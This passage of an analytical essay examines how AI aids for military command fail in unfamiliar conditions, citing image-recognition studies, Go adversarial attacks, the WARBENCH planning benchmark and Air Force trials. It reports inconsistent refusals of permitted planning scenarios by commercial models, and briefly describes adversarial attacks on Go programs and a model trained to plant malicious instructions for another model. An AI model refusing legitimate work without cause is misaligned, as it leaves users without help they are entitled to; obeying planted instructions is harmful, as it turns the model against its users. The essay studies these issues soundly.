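Errors also add up, since a commander rarely acts on a single image. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right on 95% of images but has to check 30 images of each item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. On a battlefield the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same snow covers every tank. The aid is therefore more likely to get every image right in good conditions, but in bad conditions it may miss the whole company, and a second image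 of the same tanks will not correct the first.

### Shortcuts

A trained model uses whatever patterns distinguish the right answers in its training data. Some of these patterns, called shortcut features, have no necessary connection to the right answer. An example is the field a tank was parked in.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much recognition depends on the vehicle itself in synthetic aperture radar, which makes images of the ground at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared radar recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten kinds of military vehicle, and modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared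 with 10% for guessing. The likely reason is that each type of vehicle was imaged on its own patch of ground, though the details of the collection aren't public.

Shaya then used a newer, larger dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. He trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes, where random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

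| What the network was shown | New images from the training scenes | Images from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background improved the network's performance in the new scenes, so the shortcut had become a handicap, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The square that Shaya left visible was much larger than most of the vehicles, so it still showed some ground, and the true effect of the background may be larger. Even so, much of the loss probably comes from the vehicles themselves looking different on radar among walls and trees. Removing shortcuts would help, but it would not make such a recogniser fit for use in a new place.

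Shaya also tested a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 varied radar images, hoping it would learn better features. It relied on the background more than an ordinary network did and scored 16.8% in the new scenes. In the benchmark's official results, the same network beats the ordinary one in those scenes but scores only 19.5%.

### Recognisers in snow, jungle and at a new angle

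The best-known military case is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. Its early training footage came mostly from the Middle East, where US drones were flying. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the team used the algorithms in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, the models had succeeded about 70% of the time in Afghanistan.

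Early in 2022 the same thing happened in Ukraine. The algorithms struggled with snow, and they could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not be used to judge whether a strike had succeeded. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent summary of American reporting, relays figures published by Bloomberg in which soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. There is no figure for soldiers in snow, so we can't tell how much of the drop was specific to the machine. These accounts are good evidence that the drop was large, but they don't establish its exact size, partly because none of them explains how the testers measured success.

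A change of viewing angle can reduce an AI's accuracy as much as a change of weather. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental target recogniser that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. Its developers had trained it on images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was correct about 25% of the time.

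Simpson's example changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which caused the failure. Shaya's experiments isolate the angle. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. With the amount of training data held constant, networks averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Fifteen degrees is a small difference for an aircraft that has had to change its route to avoid air defences.

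### Confident errors

Simpson was more worried by the recogniser's estimate of its own accuracy, which was 90%, than by its actual accuracy of 25%. An operator who believed the estimate would expect 90 of every 100 targets it identified to be correct, when only 25 would be.

Most image recognisers can give near-certain scores to unfamiliar images because of how they calculate those scores. A network trained on ten types of vehicle typically divides 100% among the ten according to how closely the image resembles each, with no share for "something else". An image of an eleventh vehicle, or of a familiar one from a strange angle, can resemble one type slightly and the other nine not at all, and the network then gives that one type a score near 100%. Training usually rewards high scores on the right answers, so developers may never see a reason to make the network give lower scores to images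 unlike its training data.

Engineers can correct some of this. Stadelmann and colleagues list several methods, such as comparing the outputs of a group of models or adjusting the scores to match measured accuracy. They add that commercial systems often omit these methods, and that none of the methods removes the problem. Adjusting the scores is limited because engineers match them to accuracy on the cases they have, which come from P.

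### An enemy who looks for the weak spot

People, unlike weather, can deliberately try to defeat a recognition system. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes an experiment from a book by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

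Any sentry would have noticed Marines giggling under a box. The system's training data showed people walking, and within a day the Marines found ways of moving that the data did not cover. This was one small trial of an early system, and Scharre said it did not show what AI could do even in 2023. Better detectors would probably catch the somersaults. The more lasting lesson is that the Marines chose the test cases, as an enemy could. In the worked example, an enemy who can tell which cases are novel will present only those, and the aid's accuracy will fall to 50%, whatever its average was.

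The board game Go provides much stronger evidence, because Go programs play far better than any human and the rules never change. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program that was trained against KataGo, a leading Go program, and beat it in more than 97% of games. The attacker did not play Go well, but won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo's network misjudged badly. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never practised against.

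In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers then tested three defences against this weakness.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, training the program on positions that occur in the attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had, and its win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%. Another new attacker found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

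For the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker against the defender and then the defender against the attacker, over nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat it in 81% of games using another version of the ring. The third defence used a different type of neural network in the program, and ring attacks beat that as well.

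The defences made attacks harder but did not rule them out. When KataGo examined more positions before each move, attackers won less often. When the May 2024 version searched very deeply, the best attacker won 56% of games, compared with the original 97%. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, describes the same pattern across machine learning, in which each defence counters a known attack and an attacker needs only one route that nobody has defended.

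Newer evidence from language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar arms race, in which one model learned to plant malicious instructions in material that another model would read. The defenders became steadily more resistant, including on tests kept out of their training. This is stronger evidence than the Go defender's wins over opponents it had already met, but weaker than the kind of test the Go defences failed, in which a new attacker trains against the finished model.

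A military opponent might find such training harder than the Go researchers did. The researchers could try their attacks on the defended program as often as they liked, but an army that kept its model secret would make repeated testing difficult. If the army uses a commercial model, however, an enemy may be able to buy access to it, or practise on a similar model and hope the attack also works on the army's.

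### Why war data are scarce, skewed and soon stale

A developer of driverless cars can get more pictures of pedestrians by sending out more cars, but nobody can collect data on Russian or Chinese air-defence missiles that way. Probasco and colleagues point out that enemies try hardest to hide their most valuable weapons, which are often rare to begin with. Some events an aid might have to predict, such as uprisings, have a few hundred historical examples at most.

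Armed forces also waste much of the data they collect. Manson found that Maven's team was offered years of old drone video that had sat in cupboards and did not work with current systems. When the team wanted to build a submarine detector, it discovered that the Navy wiped its patrol aircraft's hard drives after every mission. Someone must also label the data before they can be used for this kind of training, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images. Service members who volunteered to label images were inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on them. The US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling.

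The surviving data are lopsided. They include plenty of overhead imagery, because past operations needed it, but little from other angles. Units with poor communications hardly appear in the record, and a single busy sensor can dominate it. Enemies who hide well are missing altogether, so a model meant to find hidden vehicles is trained only on badly hidden ones.

The training data also go out of date. Manson says that since 2023 the US has gathered enormous amounts of imagery of Chinese ships. The resulting algorithms can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they are still less accurate than anyone wants. A drop of spray on a boat's only camera can disrupt them. The images also show a navy at peace, and in a war the ships might sail in different formations, turn off their lights and transmitters, or be on fire.

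### Broader data, simulation and retraining at the front

Developers can reduce these failures by adding the missing cases to the training data, where they can get them. In the worked example, turning half of the novel cases in war into familiar ones would raise the aid's score from 77% to 86%.

Training on more varied conditions does not always help a network handle new ones. In Shaya's angle experiments, a network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees. When he split the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees, the score fell to 64%, because fewer images came from the angle closer to the test. He did not test whether much more data at every angle would change the result, but a limited number of images is a realistic constraint in war.

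Simulation can fill some gaps in training data. Probasco and colleagues argue that it works where engineers understand the mechanics and can check the results, as with missiles, tanks and ships. It is therefore reasonable to train on simulated radar images of a known tank from a new angle, although *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the gap between simulation and reality among the main obstacles to recognizing targets by radar. An enemy commander's decisions are much harder to simulate because nobody knows the rules behind them well enough to write them down.

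The most convincing reply comes from Ukraine, where armies have retrained their models during the fighting. After Maven's poor start there in 2022, the US team collected new satellite images, including some of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes retraining overnight, but she stressed to The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both can be true, because retraining is quick once someone has collected and labelled the images. The team also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. Long afterwards, Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre, or 2,000 in an area of 10 by 20 kilometres.

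Ukraine has since made retraining routine. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian companies train and check their algorithms on combat data. A second platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds millions of battlefield images, and in August Ukraine agreed to open it to Britain. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms will be able to train models there without taking the data away. According to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on these data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets. The scale is impressive, but the 70% figure does not measure accuracy, because it leaves out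 false alarms and does not separate new kinds of target from old ones.

Even with fast retraining, an aid is out of date for a while after each change in enemy methods. Suppose the enemy changes its methods every ten weeks and an army needs two weeks to collect images, label them and retrain. If the aid is right 95% of the time when it is up to date and 50% when it is not, it averages 86%. If the enemy changes every four weeks, the average falls to 72.5%. The aid is also least accurate right after a change, when the enemy is most likely to attack with its new method.

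Updating an aid with data on only some targets can make it less accurate on the rest. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types at one radar angle and tested them at another, 45 degrees away, where their accuracy was 22%. He then added images at the new angle for 30 of the types, keeping the total amount of data the same. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9%, and the networks labeled nearly nine in ten images of those types as one of the 30. They had learned to treat the new angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. Accuracy on the 30 types themselves was 69%, so a unit that tested its retrained aid only on the types in its new images would see a large improvement.

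Retraining also requires someone who can supply the right answers. An analyst can label a picture of a snow-covered tank in seconds, but labeling ten thousand assessments of what an enemy general intended would require ten thousand cases in which the general's intentions later became known.

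## How well do current AI models plan for unfamiliar military situations?

A large language model may need only a sentence to adapt to a change in the enemy's methods, whereas an image recogniser needs thousands of labelled examples. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then freeze its weights, as they do with a recogniser. But its plans also depend on the documents and instructions an officer gives it. If the officer mentions that drones now find headquarters by their radio signals, the model can plan for radio silence even if all its training data predate the change.

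In trials since 2025, AI tools have planned well from complete and accurate briefings, but much worse from conflicting reports. These results only partly support several scholars' argument that AI's flexibility is not enough because a new kind of battle demands reasoning that AI cannot do.

### The argument from abduction

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) quotes the Duke of Wellington's description of the business of war as "guessing what was at the other side of the hill" in its discussion of what command is. Philosophers call this kind of guess abduction, which means reasoning from puzzling facts to an explanation for them. It differs from induction, which projects past cases onto the next one. A commander who has seen thin screens of infantry cover ten withdrawals is using induction when he infers from the screen at a bridge that the enemy is withdrawing again. If enemy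 engineers then start laying mines on the near bank, he has to use abduction to explain why a retreating army would do that, and may suspect a trap.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that AI cannot make the second kind of inference:

1. War requires commanders to decide by abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither form of reasoning can replace the other.
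4. More data or computing power will therefore not overcome AI's limits in command.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first two are doubtful. Klein's studies found that experienced people make at least half of their decisions by recognising a familiar type of situation, which depends on past cases. So the first premise is too strong for war in general, though it is plausible for a type of battle that nobody recognises.

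The second premise describes how developers build a model, which does not settle what the model can do. Officers also learn from past cases, but nobody concludes that they can only repeat those cases. Finding out whether a model can explain a puzzling situation requires giving it one and examining its answer.

Abduction can be split into two tasks, thinking of an explanation and judging whether it is right. In Pfaff's example of the armour in the valley, the soldiers suggested a feint, and the model helped judge that explanation by looking for signs of one. A machine could be good at one task and bad at the other, and the trials suggest that current models are better at coming up with ideas than at checking them.

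### What the bridge is worth, and what a report means

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) take an economic approach, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data available, and judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, but that prediction is useful only with good data and somebody to decide what matters. Easier prediction therefore increases the demand for both, just as cheaper bread makes people want more butter. Because war has poor data and bitter disagreements about what matters, Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes human judgment more valuable in war.

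Goldfarb and Lindsay's "judgment" is narrower than command judgment. They count working out whether the enemy is leaving a bridge as prediction, which a machine with enough data might do well. Deciding how many soldiers the bridge is worth is judgment. Hunter and Bowen's argument is mostly about prediction and Goldfarb and Lindsay's is mostly about judgment, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

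Goldfarb and Lindsay also sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how difficult the judgment is. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, so machines have the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult judgments, so they suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command have poor data and difficult judgments, so people have the advantage. When the enemy changes its methods, planning can quickly move from the second group to the third because the existing data are no longer relevant. The enemy has a motive to make such changes, since an opponent whose AI is good at one problem is easier to beat on a different one.

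The claim that people have the advantage when data are sparse is the weak part of the argument, because people need relevant experience too. Kahneman and Klein found that an expert's intuition is unreliable without it. Sparse data could leave both the commander and the machine without a reliable basis for judgment. The claim about values is stronger. A better model can predict the likely losses from taking the bridge, but someone with authority still has to accept them. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), a later article, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars fought with AI to involve chronic controversy, and arguments about acceptable losses would be one likely cause.

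Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that commanders need human understanding to cope with new situations. He draws on the orienting step of Boyd's decision cycle, in which a person's culture, past experience and current circumstances combine into an orientation that affects what they notice and how they interpret it. Johnson holds that observations mean little without an orientation, that people keep revising theirs as events unfold, and that algorithms trained on fixed data are cut off from the wider political and military setting.

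Yet even a rich orientation can mislead commanders, as it did the Israelis in October 1973. Johnson accepts that human decisions in such conditions are far from perfect and says that people have "a sporting chance". His claim that algorithms are cut off from events has also weakened since 2022, because a staff can now give a language model the morning's reports. Researchers can test whether the model understands them.

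### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine language models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. The researchers removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and cut the larger wars down to single engagements. Each model wrote a plan, which three AI judges scored out of ten, with up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. The researchers then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

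| Model | Forces between 1:1 and 2:1 | Forces above 3:1 | War between states | Hybrid conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues describe these falls as a collapse. That description fits Phi-3 Mini, a small model that can run on a laptop, but it is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from 0.95 to 0.76. The better models also lost less. As the forces became more unequal, Opus lost 0.19 and Llama 4 Maverick lost 0.32, so the gap between them grew from 0.12 to 0.25. If that pattern holds, more capable models should cope better with the harder cases, which would count against the view that more data and computing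 cannot help.

The results are weaker evidence about novelty than they first appear. Li and colleagues may be right to suggest that models do best on wars between states because their training data contain so much about them, but the other scenarios may also be harder. A force outnumbered three to one may have no good plan available. Insurgencies are hard to fight, but they are not unfamiliar to models trained on decades of writing about Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. To isolate the effect of novelty, researchers would need pairs of scenarios that experienced officers found equally difficult, with only one of each pair resembling past wars. The hybrid category also has just 12 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could shift its average.

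No human planners took the test. An officer who scored 0.95 on the easier scenarios might also score only 0.76 or 0.60 on the harder ones.

Three of the models under test, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as judges. They took the top two places among the commercial models and first place among the large open ones. They may have been the best planners, or they may have given higher scores to plans that resembled their own. Such a bias would affect the ranking more than the fall in any one model's score. The researchers compared the AI judges with human experts only on legal checklists for 27 scenarios, where the three judges matched the experts between 85% and 93% of the time. This gives little assurance about the scores for timing or the allocation of forces.

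Some models may also have already known the battles. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could recall, but they could run their statistical test for memorised text only on the open models, because it needs access to a model's internal probabilities. Developers have also released stronger models since February, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The kinds of mistake the models made are probably more informative than the exact scores.

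### Missing and conflicting reports

In a further test, the researchers deleted some sentences from each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82, when they deleted a fifth of the sentences. It fell to 0.74 with two fifths deleted and to 0.52 with three fifths deleted.

Some of this fall is unavoidable. If a deleted sentence named the most important target, no planner could earn full marks for choosing it, however sound the plan was on the remaining evidence. The models' response to the gaps is more worrying, because they seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. When the sentences about terrain and civilians were missing but the troop numbers remained, they often based their plans on a comparison of those numbers alone.

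Conflicting reports lowered scores more than missing information did. When WARBENCH replaced 40% of the tactical facts with contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources, Opus scored 0.48, compared with 0.74 when the same share was missing. Models tended to pick one version of events more or less arbitrarily and ignore the rest. This is a serious weakness, because a sound plan would have allowed for either report being true. The test is also the closest WARBENCH comes to simulating enemy deception.

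The test may have encouraged the models to settle on one version of events too early. They had to give a detailed plan in a single reply, so they could not send out scouts and wait for an answer, although they could still have kept a reserve. Human staffs also make this mistake, as Israel's Southern Command did in 1973. The test had no human baseline, so it is unclear whether the models made it more often than a tired human staff would.

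Asking models to reason at length before answering improved their plans only slightly in the complete scenarios, raising quality scores by 0.01 to 0.03. It had a larger effect on legality, raising Opus's rate of lawful recommendations by 2.5 percentage points, from 92%. Most violations happened because a model never mentioned the legal limit, and writing out its reasoning gave it more opportunity to mention it.

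Refusals were inconsistent. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, though the violence was similar. An army could presumably negotiate for a version that refuses less. But a staff using an ordinary commercial model might not find out that it refuses questions about a particular war until that war has begun.

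### An inventive plan with a hole in it

One of the plans shows how a model can produce a new idea without checking it. The scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Government troops hold the presidential palace during a dust storm. Rebels in a six-storey building have cut the road to the airport, and a crowded maternity hospital stands behind them, across a 30-metre courtyard. The government force has four tanks with a total of 18 main-gun rounds, and its infantry have 75 rounds each. Three rebel warlords coordinate over unencrypted radios.

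The scenario offered three reference options: attacking with helicopters, tanks or infantry. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead proposed imitating one warlord on the radio, warning the rebels that attack helicopters were taking off, and sending the tanks down the avenue while the factions argued. The prompt contained hints for this plan, in its mention of the radios and its question about the divided enemy command, but the model still combined facts from different parts of the briefing to produce it.

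The plan failed on details. The model had written that the storm grounded the helicopters, yet its plan relied on the rebels believing the helicopters had taken off. It turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams without accounting for whether they were trained as snipers. To protect the hospital, it forbade the tanks to fire at the building, but it told the snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that some of those vehicles would be in the courtyard beside the hospital, where burning fuel and ammunition could kill the people the plan was meant to protect.

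Their critique is right about the helicopter and fuel mistakes, and a careful staff officer could have found both by comparing the plan with the briefing. But it is not right on every point. They also fault the model for making soldiers confirm a hostile act before shooting at armed fighters, some of whom were children, and plenty of officers would defend that rule.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

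Wilcox and Metcalf offer the most direct evidence for the abduction argument, from two exercises in July 2025. Both exercises used Donovan, a system made by Scale AI.

In the first, a team planning for US Army forces in the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan early in a wargame. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. The episode is partly about how people respond to bad advice, but the AI's output also resembled the N'Djamena plan, since it was plausible and nobody had checked it against a constraint.

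In the second exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan did not raise it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not reason abductively, because nothing in its input made Taiwan relevant.

That conclusion is stronger than the episode supports. The students are capable of abduction, and they missed Taiwan too. The facilitator caught the omission through induction from past cases, after noticing that recent classes had stopped discussing Taiwan once it was less in the news. Taiwan was also a familiar subject. Any language model's training data contain many texts that mention China, cyber-attacks and Taiwan together, so induction alone should have been enough to bring it up. Donovan probably omitted Taiwan because it stayed close to the question it received.

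This is still a weakness in a planning aid, because in an unfamiliar situation the most important fact may be one that nobody has thought to ask about. But two episodes cannot show how common it is, and Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. In the Pacific wargame, Donovan ran GPT-4o, which was already well behind the best models at the time. Wilcox and Metcalf's broader claim that generative models will, by design, "inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances" needs much stronger evidence.

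### Machine plans against staff plans

Unlike WARBENCH, US Air Force trials have compared planning tools with people. In September 2025, in the third round of a series called DASH, teams from six companies and one Air Force unit tested their tools alongside American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

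The Air Force experiment deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), most of them had trained for air operations, and the organisers gave them an hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables giving the odds that each missile or jammer would work. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, whereas the computer does not forget, according to Col. John Ohlund, who led the experiment.

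The situation was new to the commander, and these tools handled it much better than the people in the room did. This is strong evidence against the idea that people always have the advantage when a problem is unfamiliar.

The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure is for the operators as a whole, and the best human crew presumably did better. The company behind the winning tool had also reworked the briefing beforehand, correcting the format of every spreadsheet and translating the text into a form its software could use. If this took three hours and the tool then saved 18 minutes per problem, it would take ten problems to make up the time. In a battle where the facts kept changing, someone might have to redo much of this work.

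A more basic limit is that the briefing was accurate. The problems combined known missiles, aircraft and jammers in ways the operators had not seen, but the tables still gave the right odds for each one. The problems did not test what would happen if a new enemy jammer made the tables wrong. In that case, the tool that remembered the briefing best might be the most misled. Breaking Defense concludes that AI can handle a large amount of new information without difficulty. That seems right when the information is accurate and consistent, but WARBENCH suggests that it is wrong when reports conflict.

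The trial also covered only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Organisers added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", which gave her a starting point.

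An earlier round, DASH 2, shows that AI can produce options faster than people can assess them. The Department of War reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a set of 300 options would include 90 invalid ones. An official quoted in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was more cautious than the department's press release and wanted a human to decide whether an option was the right one.

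Public reports on later trials cover speed and workload more than the quality of plans. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. In the DASH round that ended in September 2026, a US Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that workload data supported the view that both services face the same kind of decision problem, with too much information and too little time. This finding is useful for designing shared tools, but it does not show how those tools perform when the enemy does something the briefing did not cover.

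### New ideas in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can produce something new comes from outside the armed forces. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is about as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

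This refutes the general claim that a system trained on existing knowledge can only rearrange it in familiar ways. Specialists had read the same literature and had not found the construction.

The proof is good evidence that AI can do the first job in abduction, which is to come up with a candidate that nobody has thought of. A defender of Hunter and Bowen could reply that mathematics is deduction, so success there is not evidence of abduction. That is true of checking a proof, where each step must follow from earlier ones. But finding a proof requires guessing that a certain construction might work before anyone can deduce that it does, and that guess has a lot in common with a commander's guess about what is on ground he cannot see.

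It is weaker evidence about the second job, because mathematics has an unusually good way of checking candidates. According to Aaronson, OpenAI also released the proof in a formal version for Lean. This program checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, however persuasive it sounds.

### What a proof checker supplies and a battle does not

A reliable checker makes a poor guesser useful. Suppose only one candidate in a hundred is right, and a model produces 500. The chance that at least one of them is right is

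1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

if the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker will find it. Without a checker, a person who picks one of the 500 at random has a 1% chance of being right.

A fallible checker, such as a staff officer or a simulation, might approve 90% of the right candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the 500, it would approve on average four or five that are right and about 50 that are wrong, so an approved candidate would have only an 8% chance of being right. Producing 50,000 candidates would not change that chance, but a checker that approved only 0.1% of the wrong ones would raise it to about 90%. An army that wants good plans for unfamiliar situations may therefore gain more from better checking than from a model that generates more options.

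Planners can check parts of a battle plan almost as strictly as a proof. Software can add up fuel and ammunition, compare a tank's weight with a bridge's limit, and measure the distance from a target to a hospital. If the inputs are right, these checks are as valid in an unfamiliar battle as in a familiar one. They would have caught the resource mistake in the Pacific wargame and probably the problem with the fuel cans in the N'Djamena plan. For this part of planning, the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in war comes from a shortage of feedback, which engineers can reduce.

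The enemy's response is much harder to check in advance. A simulation can rule out a plan that fails against the enemy it models, but as Wilcox and Metcalf point out, a simulation built on bad data teaches the wrong lesson. If its designers think heavy radio traffic is harmless, it will never penalize a headquarters for transmitting too much. The real test comes only in battle, perhaps after people have died, and a single result is weak evidence of whether the plan was sound.

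Even unlimited feedback would not give a battle plan the certainty of a proof. KataGo learned Go from games that were always scored correctly, yet attackers still found positions it misjudged. A record of wins covers only the games a program has played, not every possible case as a proof does. Nobody can list everything an enemy might do, so even in principle nobody can prove that a plan will work against all of it. The same limit applies to human planners, so it gives no reason to prefer a person's guess about the enemy to a machine's.

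Two differences between proving a theorem and commanding a force favour keeping a person in charge, at least for now. The first is that mathematicians had already stated the conjecture, and its terms stayed the same while the model worked on it. In a changed battle, part of the job is to notice that the problem has changed, as when engineers who were expected to leave start laying mines. The Unique Games proof does not test that ability. The War College exercise partly tested it, and the model did badly, but the model was old and the students did no better.

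Goldfarb and Lindsay identified the second difficulty. A proof is right or wrong whatever anyone wants, but whether a bridge is worth 50 lives depends on what the higher commander is trying to achieve and what the country will accept. More feedback could improve a model's estimate of how many people would die, but it could not settle whether the bridge is worth those deaths.

Better feedback would help with most of the weaknesses these trials found. Researchers could let models request reconnaissance before they plan, give them a false report, and score whether they change the plan when a later report shows the first was false. They could also give experienced officers the same task and have other officers grade the plans without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. In the N'Djamena scenario, such a test could show whether the model has a second plan ready in case the rebels ignore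 the radio message and stay on the roof.

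## What happens to a commander's judgment when the aid is wrong?

Armed forces usually guard against bad machine advice by having a person make the final decision. The Department of War relies on this safeguard when it says its agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It works only if the person notices that the advice is bad and has time to act. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

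People can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Psychologists call the first error automation bias when people skip the checking they would otherwise have done. Training that reduces one error can easily increase the other, so a fair test of the safeguard has to count both.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 of them to reroute flights around bad weather with a computer's help. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They were not in combat, but they had to revise a plan that no longer suited the conditions, using a forecast that might be wrong.

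Ten pilots used each of three versions of the aid. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out fuel, time and altitude. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the automatic version, the computer suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one. All three versions offered the same weather data and left the final choice to the pilot.

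The computer had one important flaw, which was that its route search treated the forecast as certain.

| Case | Quality of the computer's suggestion | Sketching pilots who chose it or went the same way | Request pilots | Automatic pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | The best available | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
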